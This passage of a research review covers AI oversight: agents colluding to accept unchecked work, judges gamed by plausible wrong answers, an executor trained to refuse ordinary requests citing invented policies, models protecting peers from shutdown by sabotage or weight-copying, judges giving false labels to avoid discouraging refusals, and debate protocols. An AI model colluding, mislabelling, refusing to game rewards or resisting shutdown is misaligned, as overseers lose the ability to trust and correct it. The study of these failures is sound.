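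Luo and colleagues introduce their game with a more dramatic case. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, which were supposed to be isolated, used a package repository as a message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents coordinated, whereas the ones in the game mostly seem to arrive at the same behaviour separately, each by learning from its own feedback. "Collusion" is a reasonable word for the outcome, two agents accepting each other's work without the required evidence, as long as it isn't taken to imply that the agents planned it.

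### Paying for evidence instead of lucky guesses

Since the trouble comes from a reward that ignores the log, Luo and colleagues trained the agents with one that depends on it. They call the method PROVE. Each verdict is worth the following:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete log received, partner's answer correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, partner's answer wrong | −1 | +1 |
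| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting always scores 1 point more than accepting, however accurate the partner is, so the designer doesn't have to adjust a penalty as agents improve. An agent that gets the log and judges correctly does better still, earning +1 instead of the 0 it would get for rejecting everything. An agent that reads the log but judges no better than a coin toss also averages 0, so asking for evidence raises the agent's average reward only if it can use that evidence.

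Software decides whether the log arrived, so there is no AI judge for the agents to fool. The software removes the spaces, cuts the log into 50-character pieces and checks that at least 99% of the pieces appear unchanged in the partner's messages.

The algorithm uses these new rewards only to adjust the model. The agents never see them, and during training they still get the old points and the old message that their verdict was wrong.

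### Giving each step its own reward

A run contains hundreds of calls to the model, and only two per episode are verdicts. If the algorithm gave the whole run one score, it would reinforce everything in an above-average run, including the bad verdicts. Suppose the agents play the same tasks four times. The first three runs each contain one acceptance without the log, and the fourth contains two. The first three are better than average, so the algorithm would reinforce the unsupported acceptance in each.

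Luo and colleagues avoid this by comparing each call only with the same call in the other runs and rewarding each kind of call for what it affects. A verdict gets the value in the table. A message gets the average of both agents' verdict rewards, because it affects what each of them can check. A private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, so a note that leads to an unsupported acceptance counts against the agent. Calls that solve the agent's own task get +1 if the answer is correct and −1 otherwise.

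That last reward may look unnecessary in a method for improving verdicts. But the same model does the work and judges it, so training one role can damage the other. To test this, the researchers trained a version without the task reward and compared the two after four rounds of training, on runs of six episodes:

| Model | Both accept without the log | Own tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 43.3% | 85.8% |
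| Trained without the task reward | 25.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained with the task reward | 8.3% | 86.7% |

The version without the task reward solved fewer tasks and also colluded more.

The full training took 12 rounds and used 192 runs of six episodes each. Six episodes are enough for collusion to appear, since it usually starts between the second and sixth. In some runs the agents could send the log through the channel, and in others it was too long. The method trains only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and leaves the original model unchanged.

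### What changed after training

The researchers then ran ten-episode games on ten sequences of tasks not used in training. When the log could not be sent, both agents accepted in 65.0% of episodes before training and in 1.0% afterwards. The effect also lasted beyond the six episodes of the training runs. From the seventh episode on, trained agents colluded in 2.5% of episodes and untrained agents in 97.5%.

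The next table gives the results for single verdicts in both settings. The two figures for wrong work in the last two columns are calculated from the totals that Luo and colleagues report.

| Share of verdicts | Log can't be sent: before | After | Log can be sent: before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepts without the complete log | 72.5% | 5.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Accepts correct work with the complete log | 0% | 0% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
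| Accepts wrong work, with or without the log | 10.5% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |

The agents solved their own tasks about as often as before (86.5% versus 87.0%). With so few tasks, a drop of about five points is still within the margin of error.

The trained agents still faced pressure to accept. Because they rejected more often, they received feedback from the software that they were wrong 164 times over the ten runs, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. But they responded to it differently from the untrained agents. Only 32% of their notes after such feedback relaxed the rule, and only 9% of those notes led to an acceptance in the next episode. After one such message, a trained agent planned to ask for the log in exact chunks that it could reassemble.

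The one remaining episode of collusion looks like the old pattern. After seven rejections, six of which the software had marked as wrong, an agent wrote that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". This sounds like a trade, even if the reward doesn't require one. Both agents accepted in the eighth episode and went back to rejecting in the ninth.

### When the log can be sent

The results are less impressive when the agents could check each other. Once the complete log had arrived, the trained model accepted 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% before training, so it had not simply learned to refuse. It also sent its own complete log more often (58.5% of cases, up from 50.0%), though that difference could be due to chance.

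But when the complete log did not arrive, as happened for 41.5% of verdicts, the trained model still accepted about 80% of the time. These 66 acceptances made up 33.0% of all verdicts. The strict test partly explains them. Of the 66, 24 came after a complete log in a slightly different format, which the software didn't recognise, and another 18 came after at least 90% of the log. An agent has no copy to compare with, so it can't easily tell that a few lines are missing. The remaining 24, or 12% of all verdicts, came with less than 90% of the log.

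Across both settings, the share of wrong answers that the agents rejected rose from 25.0% before training to 70.4% afterwards, but most of this gain came from the setting where they reject nearly everything. Where the log could be sent, they rejected 8 of 26 wrong answers before training and 13 of 28 afterwards. Luo and colleagues trained the agents to insist on evidence, and they became much better at that, but they still sometimes misjudged the evidence, approving seven wrong answers when they had the complete log.

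### Other partners, wordings and message limits

A trained agent behaves almost as well when its partner is untrained and may tempt it to approve work unchecked. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 5.5% when its partner was also trained. One trained agent is therefore enough to prevent most mutual approvals. But the untrained partner doesn't improve, so a system that relied on that partner's verdict alone would be no better off.

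They also reworded the rule and changed the message limit without any further training, in games of six episodes where the complete log still could not get through:

| Change | Untrained: both accept | Trained: both accept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reworded rule | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| 100 characters per message | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| 400 characters per message | 51.7% | 1.7% |

These are useful tests, since an agent could have learned to react to particular words or a particular limit. But the changes are small, because the reworded rule still requires the full, unaltered log and the tasks come from the same three families as in training.

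### How far the results go

The main limit is that Luo and colleagues trained one model in one game to follow one rule. All the test results come from ten sequences of tasks, which is plenty to show a fall from 65% to 1% but too few to measure small side effects. Nobody knows yet whether an agent trained on the log rule would also refuse to approve code before the tests had passed. The researchers think the same training method could work for code approval, because software can check whether the tests ran. It would not work for a rule whose evidence takes judgment to assess, such as a requirement to consider the main objections to an argument. The researchers also tested only pairs of agents, not large groups.

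A designer should probably try a simpler solution first. If software can detect whether the log has arrived, it can block any acceptance made without it. Training seems most useful where this check exists during training but not afterwards, or where the agents will also meet rules that no software enforces. In the second case, the behaviour would have to carry over from one rule to another, which the study doesn't test.

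The agents also must not be able to tamper with the check. Luo and colleagues mention that the agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own records, and suggest preventing this with signed tool outputs or with logs that an agent can add to but not change.

### Agents that plan to collude and then don't

The agents in the log game accepted each other's work without much planning. By contrast, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, found agents that talked about colluding but gained little from it.

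In their main setting, six agents share out the tasks in a software project. Each agent knows its own skills and costs, discusses the options on a shared message board, and then claims one task or none. The team scores more for claiming more tasks and more important ones. It loses points for high costs and for two agents claiming the same task. Because the score is a formula, the researchers can calculate the best possible allocation and how far the team fell short of it:

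regret = F(x*) − F(x),

where F is the team's score, x* is the best allocation and x is what the agents chose. They report it as a fraction of the best score.

A team can also do badly because its agents are incompetent, so regret alone doesn't prove collusion. The researchers therefore calculate how much more each agent could have earned if it alone had chosen differently. The *coalition advantage* is the average of this loss among agents outside the suspected group, minus the average inside it. If the outsiders each missed out on 4 points and the insiders on 1, the advantage is 3. A positive number means the group did better for itself than the others did.

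For each of 19 models, Nakamura and colleagues ran ten matched pairs of games. In one game of each pair, they gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that the agents use it to collude. An AI judge rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The rating was 0.51 higher on average with the private channel (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage was 0.31 higher, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain.

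In one game, an agent called Zelda privately told its partner that it would claim a task on the shared board to push a third agent into taking a different one. Zelda and its partner ran on Kimi K2. Agents using that model often sent messages like this but didn't follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They failed to take better tasks that were open to them, even when the researchers let them choose first.

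Some of the talk may be more innocent than the ratings suggest. The agents' job is to coordinate, and they will naturally use a private channel for that. A 3 on the judge's scale means clear coordination "consistent with collusion", which could easily include ordinary planning. When three people rated 36 of the conversations, the judge's ranking matched theirs fairly well on the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred, but less well on whether the agents had tried to influence or deceive others.

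The average also doesn't rule out real collusion by particular models. The researchers ran 50 pairs with GPT-4.1-mini because it had looked suspicious in the first set of games, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). This finding is tentative because they chose the model based on its earlier result. In a hospital version of the game, where the researchers told some agents to collude, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably got what they wanted, while groups of ordinary departments often failed.

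When the agents do collude effectively, exposing their messages seems to reduce their advantage. The researchers told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to collude in the software game, and had an AI monitor read the private channel and post anything suspicious on the shared board. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 matched pairs of games.

The monitor and the regret formula might both miss the collusion in the log game. The agents loosened the rule in their private notes, which a monitor of their messages wouldn't see. Accepting without the log also raised their joint reward, so if F were that reward, the collusion would look like an improvement. Nakamura and colleagues let the designer subtract points from F for breaking a rule, but the designer still needs a way to check whether the log arrived.

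## Why judges overrate work even when they gain nothing by it

The agents in the log game accepted unchecked work because accepting earned them more points. Most AI judges earn nothing from their verdicts, but they overrate work too. A judge may approve a bad answer because the answer looks right, because the judge approves nearly everything, because it would have made the same mistake, or to spare the executor the consequences of a low rating.

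### Wrong answers that look right

A judge with no correct answer to compare with can only assess whether an answer seems right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far an executor can exploit this. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school maths problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. In each of two training rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them itself. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely. A separate program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but its results were not used in the judging or the training. Zhou calls this check a *hidden anchor*.

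On 1,319 test questions, the judge approved 72% of the answers before training and 94% afterwards, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it approved after training were shorter on average than those it approved before, so padding can't explain why it approved them. They were neatly laid out but had arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed during training. This suggests that the gap widened because approval was rewarded, not because of training as such.

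The size of the gap depends on how often the executor is wrong. With θ again the share of good results, and q₁ and q₀ the chances that the judge approves a good one and rejects a bad one, the approval rate exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − θ)(1 − q₀) − θ(1 − q₁),

which is the share of bad answers approved minus the share of good answers rejected. It can never be larger than 1 − θ. With θ at about 0.2, the limit is 0.8, and the gap after training was 0.74. When Zhou let the model reason, it was right 84% of the time, so the limit was 0.16 and the gap only 0.09. On a set of factual questions that the model answered correctly 89% of the time, the judge slightly underrated it.

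The dramatic figures are therefore largely due to the format that kept the model's accuracy low. But executors are also often wrong on tasks at the edge of their ability, where people most need help judging.

The gap can also grow without any training. Zhou had the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each coding problem and choose the one it rated best. The model's approval rate exceeded the pass rate on hidden tests by 20 points for single programs and by 59 points for the chosen ones, although the chosen programs passed about as often (29% versus 27%).

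An executor doesn't always find the judge's weakness. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, approval rose in only three of five training runs.

### Larger judges and panels

A natural response is to use a different judge, or several. Zhou showed the Qwen3-4B answers to other models, which had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
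| Qwen3-4B (the executor's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The figures come from the panel's best training run. Over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average.

The blind spot that Zhou says the judges share explains only part of the panel's failure. Answers trained to convince Qwen did also become more convincing to Llama and Gemma, and in the run shown, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers. But each judge was lenient enough that all three would still have accepted about 497 wrong answers if they had kept their own acceptance rates and made their mistakes independently.

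Using the panel's approval as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The acceptance rate of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems itself when Zhou let it reason, so it had the ability to catch most of the errors. Telling it to recompute each answer and reject when unsure hardly helped, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing it with the executor's, it accepted only 1.2% of them, even though the executor's answer was visible throughout. It seems that a judge that hasn't written down its own answer often arrives at the executor's when it recomputes.

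Having the judge solve each problem without seeing the executor's answer also worked as a training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training.

Answering first requires a result that a program can compare exactly, such as a number, and a judge that can solve the task. Many tasks don't meet these requirements. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. Other weak judges may well have the same problem.

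### A trick that fooled several judges

An essay has no single right answer that a judge could write down first. For such tasks, a designer might hope that a judge does better if it reasons before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this idea. The researchers used scores from the model gpt-oss-120b as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, which ran from 0 to 9, and then trained executors to get high scores from the smaller judges.

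Executors trained against judges that didn't reason soon received near-maximum scores from their own judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges only delayed this. Executors trained against reasoning judges scored well with both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b, but reading their outputs showed that these high scores were misleading.

One of these executors, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed, it refused, cited a policy it had made up, and praised its own refusal. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to counter it, but gpt-oss-120b still gave these responses high scores.

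The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing portion of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this executor's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. This ranked the executor, a small model that mostly refused to write, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. Executors based on two other models didn't do nearly as well, so the result may depend on what a model happens to try during training.

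These judges seem to have accepted the executor's own account of what the task required. They weren't responding to plausibility in the ordinary sense, because a person would notice this trick immediately. The experiment also had no ground truth, because its standard of quality was another AI judge. If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they would have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem.

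Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the difference either. A non-reasoning judge with scoring guidelines agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as the best reasoning judge did (89.7 versus 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Executors trained against the non-reasoning judge still learned to exploit it.

### Judges that approve nearly everything

Judges often approve too much even when no executor has been trained to fool them. In Jain and colleagues' study of student programs, the judges recognised almost all the valid comments but caught few of the invalid ones. Checking such a comment takes some work because the judge has to infer what the student intended, find out what the program does instead, and assess both the diagnosis and the suggested fix.

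Jain and colleagues call this tendency "agreeableness", but we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a judge misses the mistakes or is reluctant to object. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also rejected the most valid ones, 16.2%. More than nine in ten comments are valid, so at those rates it rejects almost four valid comments for every invalid one it catches.

Some of the effect seems to be reluctance, because instructions can change it. When Zhou had Llama and Mistral models judge the same programs under strict and lenient instructions, the models rejected too many under the strict ones and approved far too many under the lenient ones. A judge can also be too harsh from the start, like the one in Zhuge and colleagues' experiment that only read what it was given. Stricter instructions make a judge reject work more often, but they don't necessarily help it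 tell good work from bad.

If most judges wrongly approve a piece of work, a majority vote will approve it too. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Letting any four judges veto a comment caught 30.9% of the invalid ones and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones. With this rule, the estimated share of valid comments was within 2.8 percentage points of the truth for each of the six models that human experts had checked, while a single judge's estimate could be off by as much as 17.6 points.

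Out of every 100 comments, the panel wrongly rejected about four and wrongly approved about five. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so the panel can estimate the overall share of good comments quite well even though it approves 69% of the bad ones. The researchers also needed human labels to find out that four was the right number of vetoes.

### When a model judges its own work

In many pairs, the same model acts as executor and judge. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied an early example in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, and a second copy scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Three people also scored each version using the same criteria. The judge's scores started close to the human scores but then rose well above them, and the human scores fell in the last round. Judge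 and human scores rose together only for grammar and punctuation. Nobody trained the model between rounds, so the exchange of essays and feedback was enough to produce reward hacking.

A simple preference for its own writing does not seem to explain GPT-3.5's inflated scores, because another copy that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way, but with 23 essays per setting, they could easily have missed a smaller effect. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and in its later rounds the human scores also rose.

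A researcher measuring whether models favour their own answers has to rule out that those answers are better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

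Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It judged every pair twice, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted a baseline, which is how often the model twice chose one particular answer when neither was its own. A positive difference means that the model favours itself:

| Model | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference (points) |
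|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

LongCat and Claude were the two extremes. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Averaged over all 20, the difference was less than 2 points. Judges therefore don't favour their own answers as a general rule, although a particular judge's bias can be large enough to matter. Capability doesn't seem to remove this bias. Of the 13 models that could reliably tell a much better answer from a much worse one, six still noticeably favoured their own answers and four favoured those of other models.

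The method doesn't fully separate a model's preference for its own answers from its preference for a style. A model that rates numbered steps highly will probably also write them, so it will choose its own answers even without recognising them. The baseline can't remove this effect because it covers only comparisons between other models' answers, and averages the results with each answer treated in turn as the target. The two scoring models also disagreed by about half a point on average, so some answers treated as equally good may not have been.

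Whatever the cause, a designer can reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues asked four of the self-favouring models to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### When the judge would have made the same mistake

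Choosing a different model as the judge may not help if the two think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' answers are. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

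Here c_obs is how often the two models agree on multiple-choice questions, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right 49% of the time, and both would pick the same wrong option another 3% of the time, so c_exp is 0.52. If they agree on 76% of the questions, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

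Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge. The judges approved more answers from models similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and approval averaged 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but after the researchers controlled for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

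For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. The judge overrated both models, but it overrated Qwen2.5-7B by so much more that it ranked the less accurate model higher.

A judge can overrate an answer without favouring the executor, because the two may share a mistake. If both have wrongly learned that a certain reaction releases heat, the judge will approve an answer with this mistake and reject a correct one. Making the judge answer first, as Zhou did, won't catch the mistake, because judge and executor will give the same wrong answer.

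Models' mistakes may also become more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though they compared each model only with models from other developers. A panel of the best available judges might therefore offer less protection than its size suggests. These are correlations from models released by early 2025, and nobody made a model less similar to its judge to see whether its ratings fell. The comparison also used multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence of how similar models are when they write code or carry out long tasks.

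### Judges that protect the agent they judge

In all these cases, the judge could be trying to give an honest verdict. Some experiments suggest that a judge may also knowingly give a wrong verdict if an honest one would harm the agent it is judging or change how future models behave.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model will protect another model without being asked. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers, from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, gave models a task that would result in another model being shut down, and told them about their past interactions with it. All eight models sometimes protected the other model by introducing deliberate errors into their responses, disabling the shutdown process, pretending to cooperate, or copying its weights elsewhere, at rates of up to 99%. They protected cooperative partners more often, but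 also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

A judge whose low score would lead to a shutdown is in a similar position. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the core experiments on five of the models and confirmed that they protect their peers and that past cooperation matters. But it found no significant difference when the peer was a human employee who might be fired, so the protection may have little to do with loyalty among AI systems. The models may have learned from human writing that decent people don't get a good colleague dismissed.

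*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested judges directly on 18 selected records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some of the instructions were to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others were to maintain a mass surveillance system. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was "non-compliant" because the model had refused.

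The standard prompt told the judge that it was an automated classifier in its own developer's training pipeline. Records it labelled non-compliant would serve as negative examples, to discourage such behaviour in future models. In this situation, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of 90 calls each. Their reasoning often acknowledged the refusal and then objected to what the correct label would be used for. Lynch and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping the records the same:

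| Share of wrong labels | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct label would discourage refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Correct label would no longer discourage refusals, but the wrong one would | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| As in the first row, with the option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The records were the same in the first two rows, so the difference between the rows is strong evidence that the stated consequence changed the verdicts. Removing the sentence about consequences reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 27.8%. The remaining errors may have a more innocent explanation, since some judges argued that a model which refuses for ethical reasons is complying with its developer's rules. The stricter definition was meant to rule out that interpretation.

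Under that definition, Mythos Preview mostly stopped giving wrong labels by giving no valid label, which it did in 75.6% of calls. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. An open refusal is much better than a false label, because the people running the system can see that something is wrong. But even with an explicit option to decline, some Claude judges chose the false label. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26.7% of calls.

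One objection is that these scenarios are contrived. Lynch and colleagues say they were looking for failures. They picked records about values that Claude models often defend, and the model in every record was also a Claude. Models from other developers gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of calls, but the researchers didn't search for issues that might lead those models to mislabel records. Most real prompts also don't include a claim that an honest verdict will make future models obey instructions to help with mass surveillance. The percentages are therefore very weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, and the experiment doesn't include routine work such as a refund or a bug fix.

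The objection is weaker against the finding that a judge's verdict can depend on the consequences it expects the verdict to have. Developers use judges in training pipelines, and a capable model may be able to guess this without being told. The effect also appeared in a longer task, where an AI auditor questioned another model over many turns and then labelled its behaviour. As the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs when the correct one would have discouraged refusals, but never when the consequences were reversed.

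Lynch and colleagues worry about a case where a research agent sabotages an experiment it objects to, and a judge with the same objection doesn't report it. They observed these two behaviors only in separate tests and in different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a training run in 11 of 20 attempts, but as a judge it gave the wrong label in only 1.1% of calls. The Claude models in the sabotage test sometimes interfered openly but never secretly. An executor and a judge are more likely to object to the same experiment if both come from the same developer.

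## How debate gives the judge an opposing argument

A judge that hears only the executor's account has to find every mistake itself. Debate adds an agent that is rewarded for convincing the judge that the executor is wrong, which gives that agent a reason to look for mistakes and point them out.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two agents see a question and each gives an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend one it believes to be false.

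Suppose two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or summer temperatures. They follow one line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, so a debate can be short even when the full list of considerations is very long. An agent that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has abandoned its answer.

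Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. One reason to believe it is that a liar has to defend every part of its story, because its opponent can refute it by finding one flaw.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two search programs that could see the whole image each revealed three pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest side won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating all nine possible false digits. It won on only 74.4% when the liar could leave its digit open until the end, so it helps to make both sides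 commit to an answer before they argue. Unlike agents that argue in words, which can lie about almost anything, neither side could lie about the colour of a pixel.

Recent training experiments give the two agents different jobs. The executor writes a solution, and the critic writes a critique of it. In some versions, the executor then writes a rebuttal. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether the original solution is correct. The critic is there to make the training reward more accurate. After training, the developers keep only the executor's original solution, so users never see the critic's arguments.

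### Why praising each other doesn't pay

Let r be the share of the judge's votes that go to the executor. The executor's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. If the judge gives eight verdicts, the rewards look like this:

| Votes for the executor | Executor | Critic | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the payoffs in the same way, with r as the probability that the judge accepts the executor's claim.

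In the invented game where two agents rated each other, both earned the most by idling and giving each other 10s. In a debate, a critic that praises the executor loses its own reward, and the executor can't compensate it without losing just as much. Taking turns doesn't help either, because a critic that concedes one debate in return for an easy win in the next earns 0 and then 1. That averages one half, the same as two evenly matched agents would get by arguing properly.

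Irving and colleagues warn against changing debate to reward both agents whenever both appear honest. Since the designer can't define honesty in advance, the agents could tell lies that are consistent with each other and both get the reward.

The formula has a weakness, though, because r depends only on what the judge believes. If long critiques impress the judge, the critic can earn more by writing them. An agent that expects to lose also has a reason to try to mislead the judge, since it would be little worse off if the attempt failed.

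### How far a debate could extend the judge's reach

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Suppose the judge can do only quick calculations. Alone, it can answer only easy questions. With one agent helping, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as sudoku puzzles. Irving and colleagues showed that with two agents arguing over many rounds, the judge can in theory settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class is almost certainly much larger than the set of questions the judge can answer with one agent's help.

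Counting primes is one example. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose the executor says there are 78,500. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two numbers add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and the critic says which. The executor then has to split that half the same way. After about 20 halvings, the two agents disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false total without counting the primes.

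This guarantee assumes optimal play. The critic must always know which half is wrong, and may have to count the primes itself to find out. Irving and colleagues allowed the agents unlimited computing power and called the result an analogy, since no trained model could solve all such problems. They also replaced the human judge with an algorithm that always answers the last small question correctly.

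### Arguments too tangled to check

A critic can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose the executor claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The critic can quickly test whether the number is prime and find that it isn't, but no publicly known method can factor such a number in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. The executor divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, the executor only has to defend a true claim.

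*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain *obfuscated arguments*. The problem had already come up in debates between humans in front of human judges. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often make arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this.

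A designer could require the executor to write out its whole argument in advance, in enough detail for the judge to check any part. Under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, an agent arguing for the correct answer can then win even with limited computing power. But for a large change to a program, the executor would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of the brevity that made debate attractive.

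### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the debate short by giving the executor's opponent an easier job. The executor, which they call the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the *estimator*, states how likely each subclaim is to be true but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and after the last round the judge checks one small claim directly.

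In the last round, the prover's reward is

a(o − p),

where p is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, and o is 1 if the judge finds it true and 0 otherwise. The prover chooses a, which is +1 if it called the probability too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it had no objection. The estimator gets the same amount with the opposite sign.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and the prover objects that this is too high. The prover gains 0.9 if the claim is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. If such claims are true nine times out of ten, these gains and losses average out to zero, so the prover can gain on average only if it has information that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect.

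Earlier rounds work in much the same way, but use the estimator's own probabilities for the new subclaims instead of the judge's finding. The estimator therefore loses points if it contradicts its previous estimate and the prover spots the direction of the error. More points are at stake in each successive round, so an honest prover can recover earlier losses when the estimator's mistake is revealed.

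If one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent can tell which, the estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being it. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the estimator is off by at most 0.01 in the next round. The estimator has rejected the main claim without locating the error, and the prover has gained almost nothing by hiding it.

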